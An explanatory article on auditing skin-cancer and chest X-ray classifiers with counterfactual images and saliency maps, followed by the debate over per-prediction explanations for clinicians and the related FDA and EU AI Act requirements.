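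The three researchers who did the COVID-19 audit met this problem when they began to audit skin-cancer classifiers with two dermatologists, Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes trying three kinds of saliency map: Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP, which took about an hour per image, replaces many different sets of patches with the image's average colour and calculates each patch's share of the resulting changes in score. The team learned from the maps only that the classifier might focus on the lesion, and even that depended on the method.

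Counterfactual images of the same lesions were more informative. In these images, darker pigment, more colours, redness and a "blue-white veil" (a hazy bluish area) all appeared to raise the score. The team therefore based its audit on counterfactuals. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. A revised version, more cautious in places, is a chapter of DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024).

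### Five systems

| System | Origin | Training photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a 2017 classifier famous for "dermatologist-level" performance | Dermoscopic and ordinary |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier, a later version of which has European approval | Ordinary |
| Competition-style model | Smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 melanoma contest | Dermoscopic |
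| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Unpublished |

The team extracted the apps' networks from their Android installation files. The contest winner was too large to audit because it combined 90 networks and ran each on eight versions of every photograph, so the team trained three networks on the same data instead. These reached an AUC of 0.966 in cross-validation, compared with the winner's 0.985. The developers of several other prominent systems declined to share their models, and ModelDerm's developers withheld their latest version because they planned to sell it.

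DeGrave and colleagues tested how well all five could distinguish melanomas from the benign lesions that resemble them. They used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC, a large public archive, and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online dermatology atlases. The third set, DDI, had 282 ordinary photographs from Stanford's clinics. Only this set was certain not to overlap with any system's training data, because Stanford had not yet released it when the team obtained the systems.

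None of the five systems performed satisfactorily on DDI. This doesn't show that they relied on shortcuts, because DDI has more patients with dark skin and more rare diseases than the other sets, and every lesion in it had been biopsied, which doctors usually request only when they are unsure. The competition-style model did better than the other four on ordinary photographs, even though its training set had none. The systems' ranking changed from one set to the next, and the team took this as a hint that the systems relied on different features.

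### Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration

To find those features, the team adapted Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which Singla, Pollack and colleagues introduced in 2020. Unlike CycleGAN, which the COVID-19 audit used, this method uses the classifier to train the generator, so the generator learns which alterations change that classifier's score.

The generator G receives a photograph x and a target score t, and tries to produce a version of x that the classifier f will score at t. There are ten possible targets, from 0.05 to 0.95. Training reduces the sum of three penalties. The first one makes the score come out right. If p = f(G(x, t)) is the score of the altered photograph, the penalty is the average of

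t ln(t / p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t) / (1 − p))

With a target of 0.95, the penalty is 0.49 for an altered photograph that scores 0.5, 0.02 for one that scores 0.9, and zero for one that scores 0.95.

This penalty alone would be useless, because tiny, meaningless changes to many pixels can often change a neural network's score a lot. A second penalty therefore favors realistic images. As in CycleGAN, a discriminator D gives higher values to images that look like real photographs. The penalty is −E[D(G(x, t))], where E again denotes an average.

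The third penalty keeps the altered photograph close to the original:

E[|x − G(x, s)| + |x − G(G(x, t), s)|]

Here s is the target nearest to the score of the original photograph. The first term penalises the generator for altering a photograph that already matches the target score. The second applies CycleGAN's round-trip requirement, penalising differences between the original photograph and one altered to score t and then back. The original method gave this penalty a weight of 100. The team lowered the weight until people could see the alterations, and settled on 3.

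*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) describes a trade-off in such methods. Searching for the smallest change that alters a prediction tends to produce implausible images, while a generator with too much freedom introduces differences unrelated to the prediction.

For each photograph, the team generated a "benign" version with a target of 0.05 and a "malignant" one with a target of 0.95. In one example, Scanoma scored the two versions 0.08 and 0.94. The benign version had lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. Comparing the two versions with each other, and not with the original, helps avoid mistaking changes introduced by the generator for features that affect the classifier's score. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions will be blurred, so blur won't appear as a difference between them.

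### A red dot in the corner

The team also corrected a fault in the original method, whose discriminator compared each altered photograph only with real ones that the classifier scored near the same target. Suppose rulers are common in photographs that score 0.95 but don't affect the classifier's score. Adding a ruler would then make an altered photograph with that target more convincing, so the generator would learn to draw one, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that rulers raise the score. The revised discriminator compares altered photographs with real ones of every score, so drawing a ruler no longer makes the result more convincing, and it increases the third penalty.

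To test the revision, the team trained a classifier on photographs without red dots, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma photograph in the generators' training data. Because the classifier had not learned to associate dots with melanoma, a sound method should leave them unchanged. The original method altered the dot and the revised one did not. An audit needs a method that passes this test, because otherwise any difference between the two versions of an image might reflect a pattern in the generator's training data instead of the classifier's behaviour.

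The dot is an easy case, though, because it is small and separate from everything else. According to the preprint, the generators may not fully separate features such as skin tone and lighting, which look similar in a photograph. When the team retrained a generator for Scanoma, the same kinds of features changed, so the results do not seem to depend on one particular training run.

They trained ten generators, one for each pairing of a system with one of the two larger image sets. Each took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics processor. They used a generator design closer to CycleGAN's because the original one lost fine details such as hairs.

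### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs

Cai and Daneshjou, both dermatologists with six years' experience, identified what differed between the two altered versions of each photograph. They first rejected photographs with obvious flaws, such as the droplet-like blobs that generators sometimes leave. The team also required that the two versions fall on opposite sides of the system's decision threshold. To compare the five systems fairly, they kept an original photograph only if its altered versions passed for every system. That left 100 photographs from ISIC and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k, or 960 pairs across the five systems.

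For each pair, the dermatologists separately recorded which version looked more like a melanoma, what differed, and which version had more of it. They did not know which version was meant to be malignant or which system it came from, and the pairs appeared in random order. At first they described the differences in their own words, such as "skin lines more prominent". After each dermatologist had assessed 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a list they could choose from or add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take one person about 24 hours.

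That is far more systematic than looking at a few heat maps. The blinding matters because the readers were also study authors. They could still miss a feature that no dermatologist would think to describe.

### Pigment, hair and pink skin

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every system and both kinds of photograph, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It nearly always appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The other findings were more mixed.

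| Feature | Version with more of it |
| --- | --- |
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant |
| Darker surrounding skin, in ordinary photographs | Malignant |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the system |
| Hair | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in ordinary photographs |
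| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin, in dermoscopic images | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |
| Pink tint, in dermoscopic images | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |

ModelDerm was the exception, possibly because its developers never trained it on dermoscopic images. Its outputs for those images disagreed more often than chance would predict with the dermatologists' judgments of which version looked malignant. Scanoma's outputs matched those judgments best, although other systems detected melanoma more accurately.

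DeGrave and colleagues also used the method to examine individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network. The study's dermatologists would have biopsied the lesion for the same reasons, so the error is forgivable. The lack of a net-like texture on the surrounding skin contributed to another false alarm. ModelDerm missed a melanoma but scored an altered image of it, with a lighter lesion and less hair, as malignant. There is no obvious medical reason why either change should raise the score.

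### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

A trained generator produces the counterfactuals, so the team wanted a check that didn't use one. Most of the features are hard to edit in isolation. For example, nobody has a reliable way to add an atypical pigment network to a mole without changing anything else. Colour is easier, because software can add a tint to every pixel by a fixed rule. The team tinted all 20,260 ISIC images in a range of colours and recorded the average change in each system's output.

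As in the counterfactuals, pinker images scored lower with DeepDerm and higher with Scanoma. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the threshold were 0.5, a fall of that size would take a lesion from 0.6 to 0.43 and change its diagnosis. The average doesn't show how many diagnoses would change. However, a pink tint can come from the lighting or a camera's colour settings, and a system whose melanoma score depends on either is difficult to defend.

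The dermatologists had often noted darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, especially those for the competition-style model. The systems could be responding to dim lighting, or they could be giving higher scores to people with darker skin. The team ran a similar check for brightness, changing it in three different ways, but the results depended on which one they used. In the preprint, the team says that the audit offers insight into why skin-cancer classifiers do worse on dark skin. In the later dissertation, however, DeGrave writes that the explanation "remains unclear" and that either possibility may be concerning. Many cameras are set up to reproduce light skin well, so a system that responds only to lighting could still treat dark-skinned patients differently.

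### What the counts measure

The team warns against treating a feature's frequency in the counterfactuals as a measure of its importance to the classifier. Suppose surgical ink appears in 3% of the photographs and always raises the score enough to change the diagnosis. If the generator can remove ink but never learns to add it, the dermatologists will note a difference in ink in at most 3% of the pairs. They might note a slight darkening of the mole in most of the pairs, even if its effect on the score were much smaller.

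The count also depends on which changes the generator can make. Generators of this type change colours easily but shapes only with difficulty, so the audit may have missed a dependence on lesion size. The count also depends on the reader noticing the changes. Cai and Daneshjou usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared.

The tint experiment roughly tests how far the counts can mislead. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for the competition-style model, in 42% of its pairs, yet DeepDerm's output changed most when the team tinted the images. This comparison is only suggestive, because the systems' scores may not be on comparable scales. Neither rulers nor ink was among the ten most frequent differences for any system, but with fewer than 200 original photographs, this is poor evidence that they don't affect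 the systems' outputs.

A counterfactual shows that changing some set of features is enough to move the output across the threshold. It doesn't explain the classifier's error rate, because it doesn't show how much those features vary among real patients, or how each contributes when several change together. If every clinic used the same lighting, DeepDerm's response to pink would do little harm. To learn how much harm it does in practice, auditors would have to measure accuracy under the lighting and cameras that patients encounter.

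### Sun damage as evidence

Some of the background features may not be shortcuts. Brown spots can be a sign of age or past sun exposure, and sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma. In the preprint, the team reported finding no dermatological literature that established any of the background features as a common diagnostic signal. In the dissertation, DeGrave makes an exception for brown spots. He cites research finding that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around benign moles, and that looking for sun damage helped people diagnose actinic keratoses, a precancerous skin condition. Researchers had learned of the clue for actinic keratoses through earlier work on classifiers, so doctors can occasionally learn something from an audit.

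Hair and skin grooves could also indicate where on the body a lesion is, and some kinds of lesion are more common in particular places. A system that uses such clues might do well at any clinic, but doctors could count them twice, as with age in the COVID-19 example.

The direction of each effect helps to show whether it reflects real evidence or a bias in the training data. If brown spots worked as evidence of sun damage, they should raise the melanoma score, but in some systems they lowered it. Those systems must have picked up something else, perhaps a quirk of their training photographs. Pink tint is also doubtful as evidence, because it raised the score in one system and lowered it in another. Darker surrounding skin always went with the malignant version, but this consistency could come from either real evidence or a bias that the training sets share.

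### MONET

Having dermatologists describe hundreds of pairs is slow, and several members of the team later helped develop a tool that automates part of the work. MONET, published in 2024, is a model trained on more than 100,000 dermatology images and the accompanying text from medical papers and textbooks. It converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, and training makes the numbers for an image similar to those for its description. To score a photograph for "ulcer" or "blue-white veil", MONET compares the photograph's numbers with those for the phrase, so nobody has to label examples of each concept first. Its developers found that it could compete with models trained on hand-labeled concepts.

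An auditor could use MONET to score every photograph in a collection for a concept such as "ruler" and check whether a classifier makes more mistakes when the score is high. This covers far more photographs than two dermatologists can, and it uses real ones. But it finds only an association. Doctors use a ruler when a lesion looks worrying, so photographs with rulers may contain harder cases. To find out whether the ruler itself changes the output, the auditor still has to add or remove one. MONET also scores only the concepts that somebody types in, whereas Cai and Daneshjou could describe whatever they saw.

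### Skin-lesion AI in 2026

DeepDerm reproduces a classifier from 2017, ModelDerm dates from 2018 and the contest was in 2020, so the particular findings about hair or pink skin may not apply to newer products. When Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) wrote about the audit, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any image-based models for dermatology. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, several FDA-approved tools now help clinicians identify skin conditions, and these tools often show an explanation along with the prediction. Researchers have also begun to test products where doctors use them. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, evaluated one on suspected melanomas in Australian primary care clinics.

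DeGrave and colleagues want regulators to check that a product's test photographs cover the cameras, lighting and skin tones expected in use. They expect developers to benefit from auditing a classifier before paying for trials at several hospitals. They do not propose their counterfactuals for use in patient care, and DeGrave writes that showing them to doctors case by case would need separate studies.

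An outside audit of a current product would be difficult because training the generator requires the classifier's internal values, which are used to calculate how each change to a photograph would affect the score. The two apps could be inspected because anyone could download the files containing their networks. A company that runs its classifier on its own servers can refuse access, as several developers did, unless a regulator requires it.

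The computing time may fall sooner. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a method that calculates the change from "healthy" to "diseased" using only the classifier, which would avoid weeks of training a generator for each system. The paper does not test whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing.

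## The case for showing explanations to clinicians

An audit may show that a classifier tends to give pinker photographs higher scores, but a dermatologist still has to decide whether to believe the score for a particular patient. Some researchers therefore argue that every prediction should come with an explanation. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) make this case in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, which considers decision-support software from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives. They conclude that omitting explainability "poses a threat to core ethical values in medicine".

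### Responsibility for the decision

A clinician who decides whether to operate, prescribe or send the patient home is accountable for the outcome, and may have to justify the decision to the patient, to colleagues or in court. A model's score of 0.8 is a poor justification if the clinician can't say what it is based on. When the clinician and the model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the score alone doesn't help to find out which. Amann and colleagues think an explanation can help resolve the disagreement, whichever is wrong.

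Clinicians also have information that the model lacks. Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from a patient's record and outputs 50%, which is log odds of 0. An explanation breaks the log odds down into −2.2 for an average patient on the ward, +1.4 for high blood lactate and +0.8 for a fast heart rate. The doctor knows that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which isn't in the record yet and can raise lactate without infection. Without the lactate contribution, the log odds are −1.4, a risk of about 20%. A doctor who saw only the 50% would not know how far to discount it, or even whether the model had used the lactate result.

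The same breakdown helps prevent double counting, which DeGrave raised as a problem with models that infer a patient's age from an X-ray. A doctor who can see that age is already in the score knows not to add it again. A heat map centred on a chest drain would show the doctor that the model may have detected the treatment for a collapsed lung rather than the collapse itself.

All this depends on the explanation being faithful. If the model responded to a particular combination of lactate and heart rate, subtracting 1.4 would give the wrong answer. Critics argue that doctors may then get only a feeling of understanding. The argument also depends on doctors overruling a model when they have good reason to. Viñas Gómez, Blanco Bregón and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. algorithms*, tested whether health professionals correct an AI system's errors when they have the critical information, and found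 that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts the system's suggestions. An advocate could reply that this is why physicians need to see the system's reasons, but would need evidence that seeing them helps.

Patients may want reasons too. Amann and colleagues connect explainability with patients' autonomy, since people can hardly weigh a recommendation that nobody can explain. The most useful explanation for a patient may differ from the one a doctor prefers. According to a news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. From a counterfactual explanation, a patient might learn that the model would have rated their risk as low if their blood pressure had been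 normal.

### What appears on the screen

The word "explanation" covers several quite different displays. For a chest X-ray that a model scores 0.8 for pneumonia, a doctor might see one of these:

| Display | Example | What the doctor still has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | A red patch over the lower right lung | What the model detected there |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier films with confirmed diagnoses | In what respect the films are similar |
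| List of named findings | "Consolidation: 0.9. Fluid around the lung: 0.2" | Whether the score really depends on these findings |
| Written reasons | "Opacity in the right lower lobe suggests pneumonia" | Whether the text describes what the classifier used |

Models that work from patient records usually come with a list of how much each input contributed to the prediction, as in the sepsis example. Some displays combine formats. Kayser, Papiez and colleagues (2024) gave 85 healthcare practitioners an AI assistant for reading chest X-rays and compared heat maps, written explanations and the two together.

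Written explanations are the easiest kind to read, though perhaps also the hardest to check. A heat map that highlights the patient's shoulder immediately looks wrong. But a sentence about the right lower lobe can make medical sense, and even describe the X-ray accurately, when the classifier was responding to a marker in the corner of the image.

### What clinicians ask for

When asked what makes them trust an AI system, clinicians tend to start with whether it works. The professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* treated accuracy and reliability as the core prerequisites for trust. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust. However, people who are asked directly may give the answer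 that sounds most responsible.

The people Cadena-Yanez and colleagues questioned nevertheless consistently asked for explanations as a supporting tool. This fits the argument from responsibility. A doctor might rely on a clinical trial to decide whether a product is worth using but still want reasons when its output contradicts their own judgment about a particular patient.

*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* weakly suggests that clinicians can find one system less explainable than another without trusting it less. In a study using short written scenarios, 68 clinicians rated the system in a triage scenario as less explainable than the systems in two other scenarios, but rated all three about equally trustworthy. With so few people spread across three scenarios, the study could reliably have detected only a large difference in trust.

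Clinicians and developers may also mean different things by "explainable". Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts talked about technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency and wanted to know how to act on an output within their normal work. Some had experimented with the systems to get their own sense of how the systems behaved. On this account, a doctor may get more from "repeat the lactate test before treating" than from a correct chart of the model's inputs.

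The clinician's role as the responsible decision-maker is also less clear in the Dutch interviews. Participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, while the clinicians described limited legal and organisational support for dealing with a system's errors. An explanation could make the clinicians' position worse if a hospital treated it as proof that they should have spotted the mistake.

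The need for explanations varies with the task and the person. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one nurse saw little need to explain a suggestion about which bed to give a patient, but much more need when pneumonia might be confused with another lung disease. Another thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one type of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth", and another senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them think again.

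Those last two comments are reasonable, but they point to a risk. Doctors judge whether an explanation is plausible by comparing it with what they know about medicine, which does not check what the model computed. A plausible explanation for a wrong prediction could lead a careful doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Why higher trust is not a better decision

Research in favour of explanations sometimes treats clinicians' approval of an AI as evidence that it improves their performance. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study of cardiovascular professionals, cites an experiment on sepsis treatment as evidence that explanations improve clinical performance and decision quality. The clinicians in that experiment rated the AI as more useful, and as giving them more confidence, when they saw which features its recommendation was based on. They found comparisons with alternative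 treatments particularly persuasive. These findings are clinicians' opinions about the software, and an explanation can also make the wrong treatment persuasive.

Suppose an explanation makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to follow a model's yes-or-no diagnosis, whether the model is right or wrong. Per 100 patients, the change in the number of correct diagnoses is

10 × *a* − 10 × (1 − *a*)

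where *a* is the model's accuracy. If the model is right for 80% of patients, doctors gain eight correct diagnoses and lose two. If it is right for only 40% of some group of patients, they gain four and lose six. A questionnaire might record the same rise in trust both times. Even the improvement in the first case owes nothing to what the explanation contains, since a notice saying "this model is usually right" could have had the same effect. To be worth more than the notice, an explanation has to raise the acceptance of correct predictions by more than it raises the acceptance of wrong ones.

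A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians' trust in AI consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. Clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and their performance fell substantially when the AI was wrong. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less than junior ones did, which may be appropriate because they have less to gain from it. But this difference between groups doesn't help an individual doctor decide whether to trust a particular prediction.

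The review found some promise in explanations, which often raised trust in very accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Settling the question requires experiments that measure diagnostic accuracy rather than trust.

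### United States: a condition for exemption

The phrase in US law that comes closest to a right to an explanation is a condition for avoiding regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, software has to meet every one of four conditions:

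- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or offers recommendations for it.
- It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

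A classifier for chest X-rays or moles fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how good its explanations are. The FDA counts dermatology photographs as medical images, along with pictures taken for some other purpose if software analyses them for a medical one. A program that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings may be exempt, but not if it also analyses the X-ray to produce those findings. Developers of image classifiers therefore have no duty under the fourth condition, but they must satisfy the FDA's rules for devices.

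For software that works from ordinary records, the fourth condition matters more. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes, and reissued the new version on 29 January. In the latest version, transcribed in the consultancy Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends that developers state which patients and users the software is for and what inputs it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, on what data and with what results. The output should include relevant information about the patient and point out problems such as missing or unexpected values.

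Most of this describes the software as a whole. The FDA comes closest to describing an explanation of a single prediction when it writes that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. Software that follows written rules can easily show this. The developer of a neural network might need a post hoc method to do something similar, but the FDA does not specifically ask for one. Its guidance is not binding, and the agency accepts other approaches that allow an independent review.

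The FDA doesn't think urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, increases when people have to act quickly. The sepsis alert in the earlier example would therefore probably count as a device, even though it lists contributions.

### European Union: duties that start in 2028

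The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems. A diagnostic product is high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most AI-enabled devices. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to explanation.

| Article | Duty | Start date for diagnostic devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13, transparency | The developer must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 August 2028 |
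| 14, human oversight | The developer must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output and override it | 2 August 2028 |
| 26, duties of users | The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | 2 August 2028 |
| 86, right to explanation | The organisation using the system must explain its role in certain decisions to the person affected | Does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device |

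An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the 2028 date. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it in full. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. They did not change the wording of the four articles. As of December 2026, no diagnostic device has to meet Articles 13 and 14. Many may not have to in 2028 either, because the duties will apply to a product already on the market only if its developer significantly changes its design after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

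None of the four articles requires a post hoc explanation of each prediction. Article 13 comes closest. It requires a system's instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 mentions available interpretation tools only as an example of what can help an overseer. A developer could plausibly comply without a heat map by providing a calibrated score, clear instructions and error rates for different groups of patients. Until the standards exist, it is hard to be sure what will be enough.

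Article 86 does give individuals a right to an explanation, but for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services. Someone affected by such a decision can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital could answer without showing how the network arrived at its score. The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify these uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

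The requirements of Articles 13 and 14 could also be reduced before they apply to medical devices. The amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it may limit them because product law already gives equivalent protection. A December 2025 proposal would go much further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply unless the Commission specifically extends them, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposed reform of device law, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform is not yet law.

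## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

Some researchers want regulators to require better tests of a model rather than an explanation of each prediction. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make the model transparent or reduce bias for decisions about individual patients. They think rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to achieve those goals, and they caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

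### One heat map, several possible reasons

One of their examples is a chest X-ray that a model classified as pneumonia. The heat map covered much of one quadrant of a lung, so it didn't show which feature in that area the model had used. As Communications of the ACM's *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* recounts, the model could have used an airspace opacity, the pale area that appears when fluid fills the lung's air sacs, which is what a radiologist would look for. It could also have used the outline of the heart or of an artery, or "an inhuman feature, such as a particular pixel value or texture", which might come from the scanner and not the disease.

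Suppose the map is faithful. Before seeing it, the doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the model responded to the opacity, 20% that it responded to scanner texture within the lung, and 20% that it responded to a marker in the corner. The map rules out the marker, which leaves 75% for the opacity and 25% for the texture. That is useful, but the map can't show which of those two the model responded to. If it was the texture, the model would have given a clear lung the same score.

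Ghassemi and colleagues think people tend to assume the model used whatever feature they would have considered most important themselves. A doctor who finds an opacity under the red patch will therefore treat 75% as if it were 100%. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes the same problem with moles. If the highlighted part of a lesion contains both a suspicious feature and a ruler, the dermatologist can't be sure which the model used. If it contains nothing suspicious, the dermatologist has no idea what the model responded to.

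Ghassemi and colleagues find similar faults in other popular methods. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for altered versions of a case, and Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs. Either may correctly identify the part of an image that affected the prediction without showing whether it did so for a medical reason. The methods also often disagree, and a doctor who cannot tell which is right may pick the explanation that seems most sensible.

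They conclude that these explanations can't justify a decision about an individual patient. The conclusion applies to current methods, so this part of the argument wouldn't apply to a future method that reliably identified the opacity.

### What Ghassemi accepts

Ghassemi still sees some uses for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a talk from September 2020, the year before the paper, in which Ghassemi called for aggressive audits to find bias. According to the summary, explanations "can and should be used to audit and monitor these systems". MIT News, describing a *Fortune* article about the later paper, similarly reports that the methods can broadly describe how a system works but are unreliable for individual decisions.

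Auditors can test what a heat map suggests. For example, to find out whether a pneumonia model uses scanner texture, they can collect films that have the texture but show clear lungs, and check whether the model's scores stay high.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue for audits, so they disagree with Ghassemi much less than it first appears. Ghassemi disagrees mainly with people who want an explanation beside every prediction, such as Amann and colleagues. Ghassemi and DeGrave still differ over rules, since DeGrave and colleagues called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical deployment. A regulator could partly satisfy both by requiring developers to look for shortcuts without specifying how.

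### Ersatz understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues make the related argument that a post hoc explanation doesn't necessarily give the reasons for a prediction. Typically, the explanation comes from a second algorithm that learns to imitate the black box (a model too complex for people to follow) using a simpler formula. It trains on the black box's predictions, not on the patients' true diagnoses, and often imitates them only for cases similar to the one in question. The imitation can't be perfect, or it could replace the black box. Babic and colleagues call what people gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", because they wrongly believe that they understand the model better than before.

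In the sepsis example from the previous section, the doctor discounted the high lactate and lowered the risk from 50% to about 20%. But suppose the model adds 2.2 to the log odds only when high lactate and a fast heart rate occur together, and the explanation method has split this into +1.4 for lactate and +0.8 for heart rate. With normal lactate, the model's log odds would be −2.2, a risk of 10%. The two contributions add up correctly, but they led the doctor to an estimate about twice as high as the model's.

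Babic and colleagues also worry that explanations may not be robust. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, for no reason even an expert can identify. They also doubt that explanations make it easier to assign responsibility after a mistake. An approximate account of the model could mislead an investigator about the cause, especially when a product chains together several black boxes that each need their own explanation.

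They think a legal requirement could also make some diagnoses less accurate. If regulators approved only models that a simple explanation can closely approximate, developers would have to avoid some of the most complex ones. That may not matter for predictions from a few items in a patient's record, where simple models often do as well, but it could for images and genetic data.

Babic and colleagues make two exceptions. Researchers can use approximate explanations to generate hypotheses, because they will test those hypotheses afterwards. When a model allocates a scarce treatment such as dialysis, fairness may require rules that everyone can inspect in advance. In that case, Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy to use a model that is interpretable by construction.

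### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before researchers found out how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good evidence that both drugs helped. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in an influential 2019 argument that medicine should judge a diagnostic model in the same way, by whether careful testing shows that it works.

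He also argues that a convincing explanation can be harmful. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. A readable model could lead doctors into similar mistakes. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission, but doctors can't tell from this why the two are linked or what they could change to keep the patient out of hospital.

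London calls a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance that their benefits make up for lost accuracy, "a lethal prejudice". Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have cancer, and a black box detects 90 of them while a simpler model detects 85. Choosing the simpler model means missing five more cancers, and its supporters should be able to say what patients get in return. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) apply the same phrase to the preference for accurate black boxes. An accurate score does little good if doctors ignore or misuse it. London's argument also depends on the simpler model being less accurate, which supporters of such models often dispute.

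### Validation, trials and monitoring

The alternative to explaining a model is to test it. Developers first validate it on unseen patients, at their own hospital and elsewhere. London wants them to use several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, and wants each model restricted to the tasks for which it has passed, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

A validation study can help with a single patient even if nobody knows how the model works. Suppose a hospital checks 200 portable-scanner films that scored about 0.8 for pneumonia and finds that only 110 of the patients had it. A doctor with another such film should start from a 55% chance of pneumonia, not 80%. Ghassemi similarly asked in the 2020 talk that doctors know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population it was trained on.

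However, validation measures only the model's output, and patients are affected by what doctors do with it. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to ask how a device performs "in the hands of its intended users", and to put more emphasis on well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. When they wrote, the FDA had cleared most AI devices through its 510(k) route, under which the maker has to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and usually needs no trial.

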